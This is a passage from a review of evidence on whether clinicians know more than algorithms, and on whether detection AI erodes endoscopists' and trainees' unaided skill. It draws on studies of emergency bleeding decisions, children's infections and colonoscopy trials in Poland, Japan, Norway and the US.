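Suppose a patient's outcome depends on X, which is in the record, and U, which only the doctor can see. The algorithm uses X precisely but has no access to U. The doctor sees both, but notes only whether each is high or low, and her judgement varies from day to day. If she uses X crudely enough, the algorithm will be more accurate, even though her opinion still contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X. Comparing the accuracy of the doctor and the algorithm therefore cannot show whether the doctor adds anything.

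### A test with identical patients

Alur and colleagues designed a test for whether doctors know something about their patients that is not in the record. If they don't, their decisions should not help predict which patients with identical records will have different outcomes. In symbols, the outcome Y is independent of the doctor's judgement Ŷ given the record X. The test has four steps.

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
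2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions about these patients turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one the doctor made for the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors had no extra information, swapping their decisions between patients who looked the same on paper would remove errors about as often as it added them. If the swaps nearly always make the decisions worse, the doctors must have been able to tell those patients apart.

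The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospital emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The recorded data were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which include pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital with bleeding in that time.

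The doctors were correct less often than two simple rules would have been. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients, and admitting everyone who scored above 2 for 66%. But the doctors erred more on the side of caution. They admitted 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with 98% and 97% under the two rules, and many doctors would accept some unnecessary admissions to miss fewer of these patients.

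In the test's 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It made no difference in the other 956, where the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine items, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

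This result may make the doctors look somewhat better than they were, for two reasons. A patient in hospital is more likely to have an urgent procedure than one at home, so admitting someone can help make the admission look correct. And if a patient went home, bled again and sought help in a different hospital system, the study counted the discharge as a success. Alur and colleagues think the procedures are a minor problem, because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided on them. They also note that the three hospitals belonged to the region's dominant health system, which limits how many patients could have gone elsewhere.

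The result also applies only to the nine items. The score omits blood thinners, for example, so a model that used the medication list might capture part of what the doctors knew.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same patients to measure how much the extra information improved predictions. They sorted the patients into seven groups whose members a family of simple models could not tell apart. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict who would do badly. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 patients they had set aside reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

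The doctors' knowledge seems to have mattered most for a minority of patients. In one simulated policy, the algorithm decided whether to admit patients in six of the seven groups, or 86% of patients, and the doctor decided for the remaining group. The policy would have admitted 53.6% of patients who had no bad outcome, compared with 77.0% under the doctors alone, and 97.4% of patients who did have one. The 97.4% is below the 99% that guidelines call for, so a hospital could not simply adopt the policy.

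### Gut feelings about sick children

The bleeding study does not show what the doctors had noticed, or whether they could have explained it. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied tacit judgement more directly in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*. They followed 3,890 children in Flanders, Belgium, who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician with an acute illness. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor was asked whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether he or she had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

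The most telling cases are the 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious to the doctor on examination. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the children, of whom two were among the six and the other 44 were false alarms. So about one in 23 children who aroused the feeling had a serious infection, compared with about one in 560 in the whole group.

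Those odds are good enough to justify a second look, but not to send every such child to hospital. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. The odds are also very uncertain because they depend on two children. Gut feeling might catch anywhere from 4% to 100% of missed infections.

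One five-year-old in the study had been ill for a day. The child's temperature was normal, at 36.9 °C, and the doctor suspected a stomach virus and a cold. But the child was drowsy and did not laugh, and the doctor felt that something was wrong. The doctor did not refer the child at that first visit, and the hospital later diagnosed a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels. Of the 21 children in the study who turned out to have serious infections, nine were not referred at the first visit. In four of those nine cases the doctor had had a gut feeling, but it was evidently not enough to make them act.

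Doctors had this feeling much more often when a child was drowsy, did not laugh or was breathing differently, and when the parents said that this illness was unlike any the child had had before. A doctor can notice these things and write them down, even if she does not know at the time that they are why she is worried.

An English study suggests that once clinicians have recorded a child's signs, their gut feeling may add little. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) describes how 518 clinicians saw 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections and had a gut feeling about 20% of them. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But when the researchers adjusted for the signs that the clinicians had recorded, such as wheezing, the odds ratio fell from 2.47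 to 1.11, so the gut feeling predicted almost nothing beyond those signs.

Alur and colleagues asked the same kind of question and got the opposite answer. One reason may be that the clinicians in this study had filled in a long form after listening to the child's chest, so the recorded data already contained much of what they had perceived. The study shows that a hunch adds little to a careful examination, but not that a computer could do without the clinician who carried it out.

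The English clinicians also seem to have used "gut feeling" to mean any serious concern. Only 3% of the children seemed just mildly ill but still gave the clinician a gut feeling. These cases are closer to the Belgian definition, but there were too few of them for a clear result. The clinicians gave antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about, which might have kept some of them out of hospital, although Turnbull and colleagues doubt that antibiotics reduce admissions much.

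It is also unclear whether experience makes these feelings more accurate. In Belgium, more experienced doctors had them less often, and their feelings identified serious infections no better than their juniors' did. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that doctors eventually learn to recognise consciously what once only made them uneasy. In England, however, more experienced clinicians had these feelings more often. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a later study of feverish children, found that a feeling of alarm had limited value, especially when it came from trainees. A feeling of reassurance was more useful because it did predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

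### The record of clinical against statistical prediction

The main finding of Meehl's 1954 book, which is better known than its broken-leg example, was that simple formulas usually predicted outcomes at least as well as clinicians did. In 1986, as Alur and colleagues recount, Meehl wrote that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies pointing so uniformly in the same direction. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were clearly better in at most 16% of the studies.

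Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This counts against relying on clinicians' private information, because they should get most of it from interviews. They may have learned something useful but given too much weight to a vivid impression.

The broken-leg example can itself mislead clinicians. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions and are wrong more often than right when they do depart from it, which in the override arithmetic means their wrong-override rate is too high. A real broken leg is rare, obvious and certain to change the outcome, unlike the impression of a doctor who overrides the software because a patient "seems the type to do well".

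This is consistent with the bleeding study, where the score was more accurate than the doctors but the doctors still had information it lacked. It suggests that a clinician's observation may be more useful as an input to a rule than as a reason to discard one. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe such a rule for children, in which a child needs further attention if the doctor has a gut feeling that something is wrong, or if the child is short of breath, has a high fever or is a toddler with diarrhoea. The rule picks up 97% of serious infections, while gut feeling alone picked up 62% in the Belgian study. However, the rule also raises false alarms for 13% of children without a serious infection, compared with 3% for gut feeling alone.

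### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein spent his studying experts who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The patterns need not be perfect, since poker players develop real skill even though they can lose with a good hand.

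An anaesthetist adjusting a patient's blood pressure during an operation meets both conditions. The drugs act in fairly regular ways. She gives a dose, sees its effect on the monitor within minutes, and corrects the dose if she misjudged it. She does this many times a week. If she feels that a patient is reacting strangely, her colleagues should take the feeling seriously even before she can explain it.

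A family doctor judging whether a feverish child has a serious infection has real patterns to go on, since drowsiness and laboured breathing make serious illness more likely, but has little chance to learn them. At the Belgian rate of 21 serious infections among 3,890 children, a doctor who saw 1,000 acutely ill children a year would see about five serious infections. In a University of Oxford announcement, Van den Bruel said that doctors now have less experience of these infections because vaccines have made them rarer. Doctors also get poor feedback. If a child goes to hospital, the doctor may never hear the outcome, and if a child she worried about recovers at home, she may not learn whether she was wrong. The small number of cases and the poor feedback could explain why the senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors'.

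The conditions apply to intuition, which a clinician who has information the AI lacks does not always need. An emergency doctor who learns from a patient that he takes a blood thinner can be right the first time she sees such a case. But she needs intuition to judge how much the blood thinner matters, so the conditions apply to that judgment. Emergency doctors have little chance to learn to make it well, because they rarely find out what happened to the patients they sent home.

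### Models that take in speech, video and full records

A clinician has information that the AI lacks only as long as nobody records it. In 2023 and early 2024, Partridge and colleagues interviewed melanoma clinicians who worked with AI that analysed images of the skin. One imaging specialist listed information the AI lacked, such as how long a mole had been there, whether it itched and whether it felt rough or squishy. She rightly added "at this point anyway", because a model that processed speech from the consultation would pick up the mole's age and any itching, provided that someone asked. Only the texture requires touch, and the clinician could describe it aloud.

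Clinicians are even more likely to lose their advantage in reading the signs that worried the Belgian doctors. A camera and a microphone could pick up a child's drowsiness, breathing and crying, and the parents' remark that this illness is different. To learn what these signs mean, a model would need many recordings of children whose outcomes are known. At the Belgian rate, it would take about 185,000 consultations to record 1,000 serious infections, which is a lot for one clinic but not for a national health service.

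Some information would remain unavailable to an AI system for longer because it does not exist until a clinician looks for it. Dr Reyes made the finding that saved Mr Abbott by measuring his blood pressure in both arms, and no earlier recording could have contained it. An AI system might have suggested the measurement, but someone would still have had to suspect that it was worth making. Patients may also tell a nurse they trust things that they would not say while being recorded.

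The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) holds that there is no technical substitute for human judgement. In the council's view, human reason is embodied, and the AI systems of the time lacked understanding and intentions. This may be a good reason to hold people rather than machines responsible for decisions, but it does not show that a doctor will predict a bleed better than a model given everything she has heard and seen.

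Hospitals could answer that question by running Alur's test on each new model. They would have to change how the test pairs patients, because no two patients have identical recordings. Even when matched on only nine items, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most of them very small. The simplest solution is to pair patients to whom the model gives the same risk. When Alur and colleagues paired patients by their Glasgow-Blatchford score, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 36 of 1,000 pairs and removed them in three. If those two numbers were close for a richer model, the doctors would probably be adding little to its predictions. The hospital would need thousands of patients to be confident of that, and the doctors would have to decide before they saw the model's advice.

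## How unaided skill declines or never forms

A doctor who has to decide before she sees the AI's advice must rely on her unaided skill, meaning how well she does the task without the AI. She also needs that skill when the software is down. And she needs it to catch wrong advice, as the dermatology experiment with CORA showed. Surveys show that many clinicians fear losing this skill, but few studies have measured whether they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, from Polish colonoscopy clinics, and the main studies to weigh against it are also of colonoscopy.

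### Practice, feedback and attention

In an unaided colonoscopy, the doctor steers the camera to expose every fold, scans the bowel wall, and decides whether an odd patch is a growth. Detection software often marks a suspicious patch with a box before she has finished scanning, so she still steers and decides but gets less practice at searching. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, also lists cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool, as a cause of deskilling.

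The doctor also gets less feedback on her own judgement if the software's box appears before she has made up her mind, because she learns where the growth is but not whether she would have seen it herself. If she has already searched that stretch of bowel and seen nothing, the box shows her that she missed something, which she could not learn from an unaided examination. The software could therefore weaken her skill or improve it, depending on whether she finishes her own search before the box appears.

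Attention can change faster than skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when detection software was running. Similarly, the mammography readers looked more briefly at images that the AI had wrongly cleared. Nobody in these experiments had lost any ability, but a doctor who spends half her week waiting for software to mark abnormalities may carry that habit into examinations without it.

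Good performance with AI can hide weak unaided skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute, and those who had not solved 3.86. The speed of the first group with AI overstated what they could do alone afterwards. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

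### A model of skill and practice

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much can depend on the share of cases a doctor still does alone. Let S be the share of growths she finds unaided, and q the share of her cases that she does unaided. Each month, S changes by

0.10·q·(0.8 − S) − 0.05·(1 − q)·(S − 0.4)

The first term stands for practice, which pulls her towards a ceiling of 80%. The second stands for disuse, which pulls her towards a floor of 40%. Her skill settles where the two cancel out:

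S = (0.4 + 1.2q) / (1 + q)

| Share of cases done unaided | Expert, starting at 80%, after a year | Beginner, starting at 40%, after a year | Level at which both settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| Half | 72% | 56% | 67% |
| One in ten | 64% | 44% | 47% |

The expert who works unaided in one case out of ten still finds 75% of growths after three months, so a short study could easily miss her decline. The beginner with the same caseload improves slowly, and only a comparison with a trainee who practised more would show that she is heading for 47% instead of 80%. If the hospital then removed the software, the expert would take about seven months to regain half of what she had lost.

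The model's most doubtful assumption is that doctors learn nothing from aided cases. If a doctor searches first and learns from the boxes, some of those cases belong in the practice term, and the decline could shrink or vanish. The model also omits attention, which could drop within days after the software arrives and recover as quickly.

### The Polish study

Endoscopists measure their performance mainly by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. The rate matters because patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

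In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tracked the adenoma detection rate at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

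Nineteen endoscopists performed the 1,443 unaided colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 in their career, and their average experience was 27.6 years. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before the software arrived (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate.

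When the software was on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This was higher than 22.4% but below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any software, although the second difference could be due to chance. An earlier randomised trial of the same device had reported a relative increase of about 20% in the adenoma detection rate. Either the Polish doctors had become so much less careful that the software could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection whether or not the software was on, such as patients having fewer adenomas to find.

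Randomised trials of detection software compare colonoscopies done with and without it, often by the same doctors. Budzyń and colleagues also infer that if using the software makes those doctors worse without it, these trials exaggerate its benefit. This is possible, but Zhou notes that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors in the unaided group had used the software at all.

### Other explanations for the drop

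The study had no group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the ADR. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which lowers the expected ADR, but more of them were men (45.4% instead of 38.0%), which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived. But they adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60. The ADR was 14.8% in patients under 60 and 35.6% in those 60 or over, so age differences within each group could still have mattered. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases, which makes it hard to rule out that the later patients were at lower risk. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether every patient in the later unaided group was placed there by the trial's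 randomisation.

The workload changed even more, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, could explain the result. A hurried doctor withdraws the camera faster and sees less of the bowel wall. The study had no data on withdrawal times, so it could not check whether this happened.

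The drop was also very uneven. The published counts give these unaided rates for the four centres:

| Centre | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest. This may be because more skilled doctors have more skill to lose, but the rate at a centre that happened to have an unusually good autumn would also have fallen without any AI, an effect known as regression to the mean. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean could also explain this difference.

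The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop was not statistically significant, which critics sometimes cite against the study. But the number varies so much from patient to patient that a drop of this size could be chance, so the result is weak evidence either way. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), which is more reassuring, although these are so rare that a modest drop in detection would not have shown.

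The speed of the drop is hard to explain by lost practice alone. These doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. With the same share of unaided cases, the expert in the invented model would slip only from 80% to 77% in three months. Real skills may fade faster than they do in the model, but a change in attention fits the sudden drop better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when they work without it.

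### What the letters dispute

In one of several letters the journal printed about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but call it skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden stretches of bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless unless a hospital fails to preserve the skills clinicians need when the software is absent or wrong.

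The Polish data show little sign of such a trade. If the doctors had used their freed attention to expose more of the bowel, the aided colonoscopies should at least have done better than the earlier unaided ones, but they did not. The benefit could lie in something the study did not measure, such as better decisions about which growths to remove.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, fear that the attention is not put to good use. They interpret the eye-movement experiment as a sign that endoscopists look for the software's markings instead of for polyps. Viewers in the experiment also mistook normal bowel wall for polyps more often when the software was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current devices do not warn doctors who expose too little of the bowel wall or withdraw the camera too quickly.

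They also think the ADR may understate the problem because it leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which can also turn into cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that deskilling could be worse for these lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and said the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

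### Three years in a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over a much longer period. From January 2021 to December 2023, a Japanese centre had detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the adenoma detection rate (ADR) with CUSUM, a running score that shows when results drift from a set standard.

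Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before the software arrived improved over the three years, even in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% did not change significantly there. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, takes this as a sign that skilled endoscopists can learn from the software and that weaker ones need teaching in addition to it. It also mentions that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners, and included developers of the software on its team.

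All the endoscopists used the software, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. Gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill that the software caused. The strongest performers might have improved even more if they had never used it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the patients in the two kinds of room were comparable. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate in the rooms without the software. They suspect that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for detection software to make much difference, and that the two groups had probably differed in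 ways the matching did not capture. The figures in the reply are also hard to reconcile. It reports 31 and 16 cancers, at rates of 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 out of 2,356 patients would be 1.3%.

If the team is right that the patients in the rooms without the software were sicker, its defence creates a new problem for the study's main finding. Sicker patients have more adenomas to find, so the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in those rooms may have overstated the clinicians' skill. A constant difference between the patient groups would not hide a decline in skill over time, but one that grew over the three years could.

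### A Norwegian trial that took the software away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Instead of using the ADR, the trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

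The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before the software was introduced, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds after removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is compatible with a moderate loss, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 would be surprising. Three of the six did worse after removal than before and three did better, as one would expect if the software had no lasting effect.

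The software may have had little lasting effect on these doctors because it helped them little even while they were using it. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss. It measured unaided performance only after the software was removed, and the experienced group's colonoscopies in that last phase took place on average about four months after those with the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, and that the Polish doctors showed it because they were still using the software on other days.

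### The Veterans study and unaided performance

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) is the largest study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers compared 42 facilities randomly chosen to receive detection devices with 97 that had none. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. These results cannot settle whether unaided skill declines.

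These figures do not measure unaided performance after the devices arrived. The researchers had no record of whether a doctor used the device in a given colonoscopy, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The data must therefore include thousands of unidentified unaided examinations. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on endoscopists' skills remains undetermined.

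The study weakens the suggestion that such software only appears to help because it is compared with clinicians who have lost skill. Its comparison facilities had no devices, and the facilities with devices improved on their own earlier results. Patients at the facilities with devices were better off while the devices worked. Dominitz said that the Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which will leave it without a comparison group for studying how long-term use affects unaided skill.

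### What could reconcile the results

The Polish and Norwegian results may differ because one study measured doctors during exposure to the software and the other measured them afterwards. That does not explain the Japanese result, because the endoscopists there also switched between aided and unaided work throughout the study. Attention may drop when the software is introduced and recover as doctors learn its limits, in which case a study could find a loss at three months but not at three years. It is at least as likely that workload and patient mix caused much of the Polish drop, which would leave less of a difference to explain. The Japanese centre may also have been unusual, since doctors who work alongside the software's developers probably know its weaknesses better than most.

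To decide between these explanations, a trial would have to randomise doctors or whole clinics, instead of patients, to work with or without the software. Every few months, both groups would do a set of colonoscopies with the software off, on randomly assigned patients. The researchers would record withdrawal times and count serrated and advanced lesions as well as adenomas. After a year or more, they would remove the software and keep measuring. A decline in performance that appeared and vanished within weeks would point to reduced attention, while one that grew slowly and took months to reverse would point to lost skill.

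Such a trial is feasible but would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group at each check. For a fall half as large, it would need about 3,400. Both numbers would have to be higher because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Budzyń and colleagues propose a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor works for one period with the software and another without it. This design needs fewer doctors, but if lost skill returns slowly, the first period will affect results in the second and make the two harder to compare.

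### Trainees

Before-and-after studies like the Polish one cannot detect never-skilling, because a trainee who never learned to search has no earlier ADR for comparison. Her results may even look excellent with the software on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials in which such doctors found more adenomas when they used it. According to the limbic, an editorial on the Veterans study warned that the software could be a crutch for trainees, causing a lack of skill and hiding it until the software is taken away. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* makes a similar argument about visual recognition, which trainees develop by exploring for themselves. These are reasonable fears about how people learn, but neither publication measured what trainees could do alone.

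The Norwegian trial did measure this for seven less experienced endoscopists, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after it was removed. But the patients were older by then, and after adjustment the rate was almost the same as before the doctors had the software. So the software improved their detection while they used it, but the improvement didn't last.

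This could be a sign of never-skilling, because young doctors should improve over the year and a half or so between the first and last phases. But Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' ADR stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, and some of these doctors may have been past that point. There is also little data from the phase that matters most, after the software was removed, when three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies. All seven had learned the basics without AI, so the trial doesn't show what happens to trainees who start with it.

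Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists. Those who had used detection software in their initial training had better quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, which is the opposite of what never-skilling predicts. With only six people, though, one or two talented or diligent trainees could account for the whole difference.

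Mis-skilling is harder still to demonstrate, since researchers would have to show that a trainee's errors match those of the software and persist without it. It could plausibly occur in colonoscopy. In the Veterans study, the devices increased detection of adenomas but not of sessile serrated lesions. A trainee who learns what a growth looks like mainly from the software's boxes would see many adenomas marked and comparatively few serrated lesions. She might then mistake unmarked serrated lesions for normal bowel and miss them throughout her career, with or without the software. A study could test for this by showing trainees from both kinds of programme the same unmarked videos.

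### Learning experiments outside medicine

Better-controlled experiments on learning with AI in other fields have had mixed results. For *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to learn a new programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not save a significant amount of time. AI users who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn as usual, while those who handed the work to the assistant learned less.

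Students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) learned more with AI. A study session without it raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Some of the advantage remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the test rules, but there was still a gain from AI of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations when the researchers excluded rule-breakers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarizes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that students who asked the AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

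The same summary describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants in all these experiments chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

This is only an analogy for medicine, since an hour with a programming library and a quiz has little in common with years of residency and patient care. But it suggests that the risk to trainees' skills may depend on the tool. A resident can ask a chatbot to explain why a stiff neck matters before she asks it for a diagnosis. Detection software doesn't offer that choice, because the box it draws on the screen always gives her the answer.

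## Keeping clinical skill in practice

No study has shown that any method prevents clinicians who use AI from losing skills. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The Norwegian trial, published the same month, followed doctors after the researchers removed the software and did not test a way of protecting their skills. No trial since then appears to have compared clinicians who followed a programme to keep their skills with similar clinicians who did not.

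Hospitals still have to decide what to do, and for now they must rely mostly on expert opinion. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. There were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally, so a panel voted on six statements instead. Each statement received at least 90% agreement, but this does not show that the statements are correct.

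### AI-off sessions and minimum numbers

The most obvious method is to switch the AI off for some patients, so the clinician does the whole task herself. For an endoscopist, this should preserve the skill of searching the bowel wall and the habit of feeling responsible for what she finds. On behalf of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. Its recommendations came from group discussion, and the reference it gives for this one is an article on teaching ultrasound to kidney specialists. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule trainee sessions without any digital aids, though they accept that these will involve some inefficiency and risk.

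The closest evidence on whether regular unaided practice preserves skill gives little reason for confidence. In both the Polish and the Japanese studies, the endoscopists did about half of their colonoscopies without the software, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice. Unaided detection fell in the Polish study but did not fall in the Japanese one. If the Polish drop was real, regularly working without the software was not enough to prevent it.

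One possible reason is that an AI-off day gives a doctor the chance to practise but doesn't make her use it. She may treat the AI as unavailable equipment and wait for the day to end. She would probably gain more if she had a goal, such as finding flat growths, and learned afterwards what she had missed.

A department can also set a minimum number of unaided cases, say 100 a year, which would reach the doctors who never choose to switch the software off. Nobody knows what the number should be. The available figures are for acquiring the skill, and keeping it presumably takes less practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of trainees that put the experience needed for an adequate ADR at 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. There may also be no safe threshold. In the invented model of skill and practice, the expert's ability declined gradually as her share of unaided cases fell,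 so any minimum would be a compromise between her skill and the help her patients get from the software.

### Simulation with planted errors

In a simulation, an instructor can show a clinician recorded cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. The software might draw a box around a harmless fold or leave a flat growth unmarked. The clinician decides what to do, then immediately learns whether the advice was right and any clue she missed. She can see more errors in an hour than in months of ordinary work, and no patient is at risk. The exercise should preserve her ability to catch wrong advice, although it gives her less practice handling the camera.

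Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, of training that improves how people interact with AI. In a related experiment with industrial controls, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of automated decision aids*) had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The experiment was small and did not involve clinicians, but it suggests that experiencing an error may lead people to check advice more thoroughly than being told that errors happen. Instruction alone did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

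Planted errors can also teach doctors to distrust the system too much. If a third of the advice in the simulation is wrong, a doctor may return to work and start overriding a system that is wrong in only 4% of cases. By the override arithmetic, her patients could then do worse than if she had never taken the course. The instructor should include plenty of correct advice, count overriding it as an error, and tell participants how often the real system fails.

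### Delaying AI in training

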